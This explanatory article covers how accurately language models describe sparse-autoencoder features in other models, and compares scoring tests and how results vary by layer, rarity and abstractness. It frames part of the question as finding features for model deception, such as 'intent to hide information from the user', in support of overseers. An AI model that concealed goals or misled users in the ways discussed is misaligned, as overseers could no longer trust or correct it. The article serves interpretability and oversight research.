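# How the accuracy of feature explanations in language models varies with abstractness and rarity

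## What a feature is and how a model is asked to explain one

In research on how language models work internally, a feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. One feature is active on text in Arabic script, another on the word "compile", and many others on something harder to name. A large model has far too many features for people to examine one at a time, so researchers have language models describe them. Either a second model describes a feature after seeing texts that activate it, or the model under study describes its own features. This has become cheap, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) put the cost of describing a million features at 200 dollars in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. But *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a way to train a model to write these descriptions, still calls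 accurate description a highly challenging task.

Suppose someone checks a random sample of features and finds that 75% of the descriptions are right. That figure is little help in deciding whether to believe the description of a single feature, such as "intent to hide information from the user". If one feature in a hundred has to do with the model's goals, overall accuracy would be 75% whether the descriptions of those features were all wrong and 75.8% of the rest were right, or they were all right and 74.7% of the rest were right.

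Published figures that look like this 75% may also measure something else. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a score of 76.2 for a model they trained to describe its own features. A judge model graded how closely each new description matched an existing one, which can itself be wrong. The grades ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the score is their average over 1,550 features, 50 from each layer. An average of about 76 could come from three quarters perfect matches and one quarter complete misses, or from many near misses.

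### Neurons, the residual stream and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in this way, with the running total called the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that Li and colleagues study, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Within each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a second block, the MLP, transforms each token's list separately. The MLP's individual units are called neurons.

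In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write and score a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. A little over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly. This was partly due to the method, since GPT-4 also did worse than human explainers. But neurons are also hard to describe because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short phrase covers all four, and an explainer that saw only the Korean examples would confidently write a mostly wrong description.

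The leading account of such neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at exact right angles, but many more that are nearly so. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, activity along one registers faintly along others. The network can tolerate this interference if most features are inactive most of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, infers that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may require cleaner directions. This expectation is based on efficient coding and may not hold for safety-critical features, because a feature that matters to a human overseer need not matter much to the training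 loss.

A neuron can also acquire several meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss is lower when the neuron has two meanings, even though there is no superposition with a single neuron.

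### Sparse autoencoders and firing rate

If the meaningful units are directions and not neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder takes an activation vector **x** and computes how active each feature *i* is:

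$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

Here *W*ₑ is a matrix of learned weights, the two **b** terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each **d**ᵢ is a vector of length one that gives the feature's direction. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, and the penalty drives most activations to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons and built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. For Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues use dictionaries with about 131,000 features for the residual stream after each layer, 32 times the stream's width.

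Their Arabic-script feature is a fair example of how good the results can be. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is only 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where it is strongly active. The feature also fails to fire on the common prefix "al-", which activates a different feature. "Arabic script" is a good description by ordinary standards, but it is too narrow for the weak activations and too broad for the strong ones. Calling a description "right" therefore involves deciding how much of this mismatch to accept.

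A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens in a stated body of text on which it is active. The rate can change a lot with the choice of text. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, over 10 million tokens of web text in passages of 256 tokens, with a dictionary of 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of the features never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times, or one token in 50,000. When they switched to text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. A feature that looks dead in one validation may therefore respond to something missing from the text used.

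### One feature, two explanations

*Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024) discusses an ordinary feature from Gemma 2B, a smaller Google model. The feature's strongest activations are all on the word "compile", and it activates weakly on some synonyms. There are two main ways to get a description of it.

In auto-interpretation, a language model writes the description after reading texts on which the feature fires. The first step is to run Gemma over a large body of text and record where the feature is active and how strongly. An explainer model then sees a selection of the passages. In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues these are 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and the explainer has to summarise the pattern in a sentence or so. For this feature the job is easy, and the existing automatic label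 did identify "compile". The last step is a test. A scorer model receives the description along with fresh passages, some of which activate the feature, and tries to sort them. Paulo and colleagues report median accuracies of around 0.75 on tests of this kind, against 0.51 for random descriptions. (This is yet another 75%: it is how often the scorer sorts passages correctly with a typical description, which is a different thing from the share of descriptions that are right. The formulas come in the next section.)

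The choice of passages can change the description a lot. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the strongest activations of one feature, the description was about buffers, things that separate or protect. With passages from the whole range of activation, the description also covered "buff" and "Buffy", the television character, and its accuracy at recognising activating passages rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, switching from the strongest passages to the wider sample changed a clear description about food and leftovers into a vague one about prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.54.

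Self-explanation does not use the texts. Kharlapenko and colleagues give Gemma a prompt that asks for the meaning of the word "X" and start the answer for it, so that the model only has to complete a definition. While Gemma processes the prompt, they overwrite the residual stream at the position of "X", at an early layer, with the feature's direction **d**ᵢ multiplied by a number called the scale. The model then continues as if the inserted vector were a word it had read. If the scale is too low, the definitions contradict one another, and if it is too high, they become generic, as in "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore generate definitions at many scales and use measurements taken during generation to pick the promising ones. Li and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on existing descriptions, so that it learns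 the task.

For the "compile" feature, self-explanation produced the word's broader meaning rather than the word itself. This problem is worse for a feature that fires on words beginning with "Char", where the model gave definitions that fit "charity" or "charming" and nobody could guess the real pattern from them. Asking the model to repeat "X" partly recovers such patterns.

The two procedures also start from different parts of the SAE. Auto-interpretation uses the places in a text where the encoder activates the feature, whereas self-explanation uses the effect of the decoder's direction inside the model. Ideally, the two match for most features, but they can differ for what Paulo and colleagues call output features, which are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by the texts on which they fire.

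### Goal-relevant features and the problem of transfer

A goal-relevant feature is one that represents or drives what a model is trying to bring about, or whether it conceals this. "Trying" can mean only that the model's behaviour tends toward some outcome across many situations. A feature does not qualify just by being about goals. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, including features for lying, deception and power-seeking. They warn against reading much into the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A feature that fires on a novel's account of a swindler could easily get the label "deception", and so could one that is active while the model misleads a user, which is the kind an overseer wants to know about.

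That is a large part of why such features rarely have labels known to be correct. Bricken and colleagues could build an independent check for Arabic script because the script occupies known blocks of the Unicode character set. They concede that such a check would already be difficult for text about fantasy games. For a goal, the check would require knowing what the model was trying to do on each passage, which is what researchers wanted to learn from the description. Unless they trained the goal into the model themselves, they have no known answer to compare the description against.

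Machine-written labels are a poor standard for judging descriptions, even of ordinary features. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero against the existing label and traced 43.5% of the failures to a noisy or incorrect label. One feature fired on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its label mentioned technical terms about computation, while the description that had scored zero correctly identified contrasts. Some features may also have no good label. OpenAI's researchers raised the possibility that some neurons represent concepts people have no words for, and the same could be true of features.

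So any estimate for goal-relevant features has to be carried over from features whose descriptions people can check. One way is to sort the checkable features into strata, groups that are alike in the properties thought to affect accuracy, and to reweight:

$$A_{\text{goal}} = \sum_s w_s\,a_s$$

where *a*ₛ is the accuracy in stratum *s* and *w*ₛ is the share of goal-relevant features that belong to it. With invented numbers, let descriptions be right for 85% of easy features and 45% of hard ones, and let three quarters of all features be easy. The overall accuracy is then 75%. If four in five goal-relevant features are hard, the figure for them is 53%. The calculation depends on knowing the weights, and on goal-relevant features being no harder to describe than other members of their stratum. Neither can be taken for granted.

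Four properties are natural candidates for defining the strata. Depth is the feature's layer in the model. Abstractness is how much the feature depends on meaning spread over a passage rather than on particular words; Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token passages to poorly capture features active over longer contexts. Firing rate affects how many examples an explainer can see. The number of meanings matters because one sentence has to cover every pattern on which the feature fires. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that tests several hypotheses about each feature, and criticises single-pass descriptions for failing on features with multiple distinct patterns.

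Depth, abstractness, rarity and polysemanticity are partly related, but they do not form a single scale. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that in vision a floppy ear is less common than a simple edge-like pattern, and that the later layers of the image model InceptionV1 have more polysemantic neurons, which fire on several unrelated patterns. In transformer language models, though, the same paper describes the neurons of the first MLP layer as extremely polysemantic. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, cites experiments in which early layers hold many features in superposition while middle layers include neurons dedicated to high-level features. The Arabic-script feature is also rare without being abstract or polysemantic. If descriptions turn out worse in some layer, depth might be the cause, or the layer might hold more features that are rare,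 abstract or polysemantic, and comparing layers alone cannot separate these explanations.

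## Choosing a test of whether an explanation is accurate

The measured accuracy in each stratum depends on the test, and different tests can rank the same descriptions in opposite orders, partly because a description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers many texts on which the feature is inactive, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't".

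Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measure the two errors separately. If *E* is the set of test texts that fit the description and *F* is the set on which the feature fires, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|F|}.$$

The broad description has high recall and low precision, and the narrow one the reverse. Much of the disagreement between tests arises because they sample different texts from *E* and *F*.

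### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the OpenAI study of GPT-2. A simulator model reads the description and a text, and predicts how strongly the neuron or feature will fire on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a*ₜ and the predictions *â*ₜ over all tokens:

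$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Doubling every prediction leaves *r* unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the relative strengths right.

Most features fire so rarely that a handful of random texts would contain no activation. Researchers therefore use top-and-random sampling, which mixes the texts that activate the feature most strongly with random ones. The scores that Huang and colleagues audited used five of each. They show how a half-wrong description can get a perfect score on such a sample. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulator makes a mistake only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of a mistake is about 0.5%.

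Huang and colleagues tested 300 neuron descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8, using sentences written to fit each description and sentences that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. Within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores did not perform better, although the narrow range of scores would make a correlation hard to detect.

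Top-and-random sampling also lets a predictor score well without any description. OpenAI's files begin with the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, so *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tried a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts and none afterwards. Over 400 neurons, the rule scored 0.227, while GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the descriptions. Chen picked the rule after seeing the data, so the exact margin means little, but any score near 0.2 on these files is weak evidence that a description is right.

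The correlation itself is sound if the texts are representative. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures by making the concept labels much too narrow or much too broad and checking whether the score dropped. Pearson correlation passed on ordinary samples and failed with top-and-random sampling. Cost is the obstacle to using larger samples. With 100 texts per feature and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulation costs at least 3,600 dollars per 100,000 features, compared with 588 dollars for detection and 676 dollars for fuzzing.

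### Detection and fuzzing

Both of these cheaper tests treat the description as a classifier. To build the test set, Paulo and colleagues sort the passages on which a feature fires by activation strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles) and draw ten passages from each. They add 100 passages on which the feature is inactive. In detection, the scorer reads the description and five shuffled passages at a time, and answers 1 or 0 for each. The natural summary is balanced accuracy:

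$$\text{BA} = \tfrac12\big[P(\text{yes}\mid\text{active}) + P(\text{no}\mid\text{inactive})\big]$$

Guessing gives 0.5. In fuzzing, the passages have some of their tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the description.

A description can pass fuzzing without identifying the right context, or detection without identifying the right token. Paulo and colleagues report a Gemma feature, described as verbs that link a subject to further information, that scores 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer can recognise a marked "is" as such a verb, but these verbs are too common for the description to help it pick out the passages that activate the feature. Another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator has to predict which parts of the address activate it.

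Fuzzing has a further weakness in that the position of the marked token can give away the answer. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, crops activating passages around the strongest token, so the marked token is usually in the centre. For 500 GPT-2 features, Chen found that answering "yes" whenever the centre token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, and found no sign that the models relied on this cue, though only a few items could have revealed it. A high fuzzing score should still be compared with two baselines on the same items: the best rule that ignores the description, and the same scorer with shuffled descriptions. Chen also proves that no rule based on the marks alone can exceed a balanced accuracy of ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation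 distance between the distributions of marks in active and inactive passages, so such a rule can only reach 0.5 if the two distributions are the same.

More generally, random inactive passages are too easy to tell from active ones. The description "the word 'stop'" would pass both tests, since few random passages contain "stop". Testing precision requires inactive passages that resemble the active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds as many as 50 passages per feature on which the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction fires. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes discrimination scoring, which compares a feature with the features that most often fire on the same texts. For each of these neighbours, the method draws pairs of texts that separate the two features, then counts how often a judge model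 picks the feature's own text as the better fit for the description.

Detection and fuzzing also ignore activation strength. Paulo and colleagues defend this by arguing that SAE features are zero almost everywhere, so most of the variance lies in whether a feature fires at all. Ignoring strength is a serious problem for features that represent a degree of something. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) built 80 synthetic features with high, middle and zero activation levels, and compared the correct description of each with one that reversed the high and middle levels. Yes-or-no and fuzzing-style tests scored the correct description higher for at most 22 of the 80.

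### Why the strongest activations flatter a description

A common shortcut is to check a description only against the texts that activate the feature most strongly. This measures recall but not precision. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of pets. The descriptions "animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall, because both fit every picture that activates the neuron. Only pictures of animals that aren't pets, such as a bear or a flamingo, would show that "animal" is too broad.

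Recall is also highest among the strongest activations. The explainer often writes its description from strong activations, and weaker activations can follow a different pattern, as with the Arabic-script feature. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the top examples were more accurate on inactive passages but lost more accuracy in the lower deciles. Suppose a description fits 95% of passages in the top decile and 5 percentage points fewer in each decile below. Measured recall would be 95% on the top decile but 72.5% across all ten.

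Weighting every decile equally is also a choice. Weak activations add less to the residual stream, and an overseer may reasonably care more about strong ones, so reporting accuracy by decile is better than giving only the average.

### Interventions, generated texts and reference labels

A description of when a feature fires may leave out what the feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could be preparing for a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. Intervention scoring tests descriptions of the effect. Paulo and colleagues take 30 prompts that end where the feature first activates, and let the model continue each one for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer model *M* then computes how probable the description **z** is after reading each continuation:

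$$S = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{i}\sim G_I(\mathbf{x})}\log p_M(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{i}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{g}\sim G(\mathbf{x})}\log p_M(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{g})\Big]$$

Here *G* and *G*_I are the distributions of normal and altered continuations. Surprisal is negative log probability, so *S* is the average decrease in the scorer's surprisal about the description. Amplifying any feature enough makes the model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal intervention strength, measured by the average KL divergence between the model's normal and altered next-token predictions. A high *S* does not show that the description predicts when the feature will activate without intervention.

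There are other causal tests. Bills and colleagues also proposed ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise in *Automated Interpretability*. Researchers replace a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measure how much the model's output changes:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{JSD}(\text{output with simulated activations},\ \text{true output})\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{JSD}(\text{output with mean activation},\ \text{true output})\big]}$$

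The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two distributions. A score of 1 means the predictions can replace the neuron's values without changing the output, and 0 means they are no better than a constant. Huang and colleagues instead copy a neuron's value from one prompt into another. If a neuron represents years, copying its value into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the tested neurons had the effects implied by their descriptions.

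Another approach is to have a model write new texts from the description and see whether they activate the feature. The score can be the share of texts that do, or, as in the method SASC that Atkinson and Feucht describe, a difference in means:

$$\frac{\overline{f}(\text{texts that fit}) - \overline{f}(\text{unrelated texts})}{\sigma_f}$$

where *f* is the activation and σ its standard deviation. The share of texts that activate the feature is an estimate of precision, so it catches the over-broad "stop" description that random passages miss. But it cannot show what a description leaves out. Texts written from "'stop' after 'don't'" would all activate the feature, and nobody would learn about "won't".

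In the remaining test, a language model marks the explanation against a reference label. This test doesn't involve the feature itself, so it inherits any errors in the label. *Descriptive Collision* adds that one description can fit many features, so even a perfect match may not identify the right one. Screening the labels helps. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model check each label against examples of the feature's activations, then judge whether the feature has a single clear meaning. The judge is also instructed to reject features that mix unrelated meanings, and not to reward labels that describe only the topic of a whole sentence. This filtering makes the test set cleaner, but it also removes polysemantic and abstract features, the ones whose explanations are in doubt.

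### Agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues compared five automatic scores with human judgement, including two not yet discussed, surprisal scoring and embedding scoring. Surprisal scoring measures how much more probability the scorer assigns to a passage after reading the description than after reading a stock phrase about unrelated sentences. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the description and passages into vectors, then ranks the passages by their similarity to the description. For both, the final score is the probability that a random passage that activates the feature ranks above a random one that doesn't.

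People rated how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, on a four-point scale. The rank correlation with their average ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. With 81 descriptions, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, so the order of the first three is uncertain. The top rating was for descriptions that matched the activations of the tokens. Fuzzing tests something close to this, which may explain some of its lead.

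The scores also measure partly different things. Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, but simulation and detection had a correlation of only 0.44 with each other. Descriptions therefore often score low on one of these two and high on the other, which helps identify what is wrong with the description.

Despite these correlations, a score is not an absolute measure of understanding. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs can get similar average scores on a trained model and on one with random weights, even though the trained model's features are more abstract, especially in later layers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in scores to pipeline choices, and notes that the corpus determines which features can be scored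 at all. Comparing strata therefore requires using the same scorer, texts and sampling for each.

### Testing a feature without a description

A low score may be due to the feature rather than the description. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure the feature's contribution without using a description. They collect 15 short texts that activate a feature, have GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and run these through the model under study. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. If a "harmful requests" feature has a sensitivity of one half, even an ideal description will have a precision of about one half.

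In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the newly generated texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. These failures do not seem to be due to poor generated texts. In a blind comparison, annotators rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features and 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000.

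The 6% may not apply to the hard cases, because Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens and features that often stopped firing when the text was cut short. In this dictionary, these exclusions removed 79% of the sampled features, including most of the rare and long-context ones.

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses a different task, intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five passages of 32 tokens, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 105 features from a small model, the two researchers found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the activating passages came from the highest deciles. A language model's accuracy on each feature correlated with theirs at 0.83. They also present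 a version that needs less compute, example embedding scoring, in which an embedding model checks whether a passage is closer to activating passages than to inactive ones. After they fine-tuned the embedding model, its scores correlated with the human results about as well, at 0.78.

Combining this test with an ordinary score helps to find the source of a failure. If people can spot the intruder but the description scores badly, the explainer probably missed a visible pattern. If people cannot spot the intruder, short passages may not show what the feature responds to. The feature could still be meaningful, since it may depend on a longer context or be easier to describe by its effects.

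### An invented feature on which three tests disagree

Imagine a feature that fires on the word "promise" when somebody in the passage breaks the promise, which is true of one "promise" in five. When researchers amplify the feature, the model writes apologies and excuses. Three candidate descriptions get these invented scores:

| Description | Fuzzing (balanced accuracy) | Generated texts that activate the feature | Intervention (fall in surprisal) |
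|---|---|---|---|
| The word "promise" | 0.975 | 10 of 50 | 0.1 |
| Promises that somebody breaks | 0.915 | 42 of 50 | 0.9 |
| Apologies and excuses | 0.59 | 5 of 50 | 2.5 |

The fuzzing test uses 100 activating passages with "promise" marked and 100 random inactive passages with random words marked. With the first description, the scorer accepts 97 of the activating passages and rejects 98 of the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.975. The second description is more accurate but scores only 0.915. With it, the scorer rejects 99 of the inactive passages but accepts only 84 of the activating ones, because some excerpts end before anyone breaks the promise.

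That order reverses when the descriptions are tested on generated texts. Most sentences containing "promise" do not involve a broken promise, so the first description has a precision of 0.20, compared with 0.84 for the second. The third description has the highest intervention score, becoming about 12 times as probable (*e*^2.5) after the scorer reads the altered text.

Better inactive passages would settle the first disagreement. If all 100 contained a marked "promise" that somebody kept, the scorer might reject only three of them with the first description and 80 with the second, for balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.82. The disagreement with the intervention score would remain, because "apologies and excuses" describes what the feature does and the other two describe when it fires, and a full explanation needs both.

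### Matching the test to the feature

Fuzzing is a good default for features tied to particular words. It takes little compute and agrees well with human ratings, but it needs inactive passages that contain the same words, with the marks distributed in the same way. If activation strength carries meaning, as when a feature fires more strongly on angrier text, simulation on texts from the whole range of activation strengths is worth the extra compute.

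Detection suits abstract features better, since the scorer does not have to pick out a token that may mean little by itself. The passages must be long enough to contain the evidence, and 32 tokens are often too few. A feature with several meanings should be tested on activating examples from every decile, because an explanation that covers only one meaning can still score well on the top decile. For rare features, a corpus may contain too few activating passages for any of these tests. Testing on generated texts can then measure precision, but recall remains uncertain.

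Output features need intervention scoring. Scoring explanations against reference labels is mainly useful for comparing explainers on thousands of features, after the labels have passed one of the other tests. An explanation like "intent to hide information from the user" describes when a feature fires and implies what it does, so testing it requires both detection and an intervention. The detection test should include passages where the feature is inactive and the text discusses deception without being deceptive.

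## Checking whether accuracy falls in later layers

The belief that later layers are harder to explain comes in large part from OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons. The researchers wrote that their method worked poorly on larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". This was a guess about why larger models gave poor results, and the evidence on depth itself is mixed.

### Depth and model size in the GPT-2 study

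The study covered GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. Atkinson and Feucht, summarizing the study, report that scores were generally low and fell in later layers. Scores also dropped sharply when the model being explained was larger.

The drop in scores in later layers and the drop in larger models may or may not have the same cause. As an invented example, suppose the mean score is 0.30 in the first layer of every model and falls by 0.005 with each layer after that. A 12-layer model would average about 0.27 and a 48-layer model about 0.18, even though neurons in layer 10 would be equally hard to explain in both. The averages could fall just as much if neurons in every layer were harder to explain in larger models. Comparing the same layers across models of different sizes would distinguish between these possibilities.

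The scores were already low near the start of the model, so depth can't be the main reason they are low either. Atkinson and Feucht report a mean top-and-random score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10, which is in the first quarter of GPT-2 XL. In the same layer, OpenAI's researchers searched for directions that are easier to explain. They started from random directions, had GPT-4 explain each one and simulate its activations, then adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones. After repeated rounds, the average score was 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons.

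So a layer can contain directions that are easy to describe even when nearly all of its neurons are hard to describe. But the search selected directions for being easy to describe, and the model may make little use of them. The result for layer 10 also doesn't show whether a search in layer 40 would work as well.

### SAE features in Gemma 2 9B

Paulo and colleagues found a different pattern in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. They scored about 300 descriptions per layer for SAE features in the residual stream. Fuzzing and detection scores were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly level after the first few.

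They do not explain the low early scores, but some of the descriptions they print hint at a reason. The description of one feature in layer 0 lists nouns for sports, social groups and objects, and it scores 0.70 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing. The explainer may have been trying to cover several unrelated patterns. That would fit the earlier observation that neurons in the first MLP layer of transformers are extremely polysemantic, although a single feature is weak evidence.

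Another feature in layer 0 fires on adjectives such as "experienced" and "skilled", and its description scores 0.88 on detection and 0.83 on fuzzing. A description from layer 40, about verbs of necessity and ability, scores only 0.63 and 0.59. Across the features that Paulo and colleagues used to compare methods, the middle half of detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85. Scores vary so much between features that a layer's median is a poor guide to any one feature's score.

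Neighbouring layers may also have similar scores because they contain mostly the same features, since what earlier layers write to the residual stream often remains there. In an earlier version of the paper's abstract, Paulo and colleagues report that SAEs trained on nearby layers are highly similar. A flat curve across 42 layers is therefore weaker evidence than 42 independent samples would be.

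### Possible reasons for the difference

The most obvious difference is that OpenAI studied neurons and Paulo and colleagues studied SAE features. Paulo and colleagues also scored neurons, using the same tests as for SAE features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median detection score was 0.83 for SAE features in the residual stream and 0.53 for neurons, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions. In Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.74 for SAE features and 0.59 for neurons. For these neuron scores, a neuron counted as active only when it was among the 32 most active on a token. Neurons did slightly worse with a looser cut-off of 256.

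This makes the choice of unit a plausible explanation for the low GPT-2 scores. It doesn't establish why they fell with depth, since the neuron scores from Gemma and Llama are not split by layer. As a counterexample, Atkinson and Feucht describe features whose scores got worse in later layers. These features came from applying a forerunner of SAEs to BERT, an older Google model, and were scored with SASC, the method that compares activation on fitting and unrelated texts.

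That decline may be due to how SASC works. Its explainer is given n-grams, which are short runs of words, and Atkinson and Feucht note that the results depend heavily on the length of the n-grams. If later features respond to longer stretches of text, their descriptions will get worse even if the features have clear meanings.

The choice of score could also matter. Descriptions of late features might identify the right kind of passage but not the tokens within it, in which case simulation scores would fall with depth while detection scores stayed level. Fuzzing scores also stayed level, which counts against this explanation because fuzzing tests tokens too. But both detection and fuzzing used random inactive passages, which rarely show that a description is too broad. If late features depend more on context, their descriptions could become increasingly too broad without lowering either score.

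Model size alone is a weaker explanation. Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B are five to six times as large as GPT-2 XL, yet their SAE features still score far above chance. Their neurons score close to chance, so size may matter for neurons and much less for SAE features. Settling the question would require testing neurons and SAE features from every layer of a single model on the same texts, using both simulation and detection scores.

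### Output features

A late feature can also score badly because its description covers the texts that activate it rather than its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It fires where the next words are likely to be about reputation, which could happen in texts with little else in common, such as a review of a plumber and a report on a bank scandal. The description based on activating texts had a detection score of only 0.6. Describing the feature as "promotes words about reputation" is simple and much more useful.

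Paulo and colleagues argue that describing an output feature like this one by its inputs means approximating everything the model computed before that point. For a capable model on a difficult task, that computation may be too complicated to describe in a sentence, even if its result is simple.

To describe the effects, they gave an explainer ten prompts for each feature, along with the tokens whose probability rose most when they amplified the feature. They then compared this description's intervention score with the ordinary description's fuzzing score. In layer 32 the correlation was slightly negative, so features whose inputs were hard to describe tended to have effects that were a little easier to describe. Because the correlation is weak, a low fuzzing score is not enough to identify an output feature, and some features score badly on both tests. The correlation was close to zero in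 the early layers, where intervention scores are uniformly small, and in the last layer, for reasons that are unclear.

Intervention scores rose with depth, the opposite of what the common belief would predict. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to late features being closer to the output. Closeness alone is not enough, though, because random directions had uninterpretable effects even in late layers. Early scores may also be low because the test lets the model write at most eight new tokens. An early feature could have a large effect on a long answer that does not appear in those tokens.

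### Descriptions based on a feature's effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared two cheap ways of describing what a feature does with the usual description from strongly activating texts, which they call MaxAct. One of them, VocabProj, takes the feature's direction **v** and computes

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v})$$

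where *W*_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step just before it. The tokens with the highest and lowest values in **w** are the ones that the feature would promote or suppress if it acted directly on the output. An explainer model turns these tokens into a description. The other method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random passages and records which token scores change most on average.

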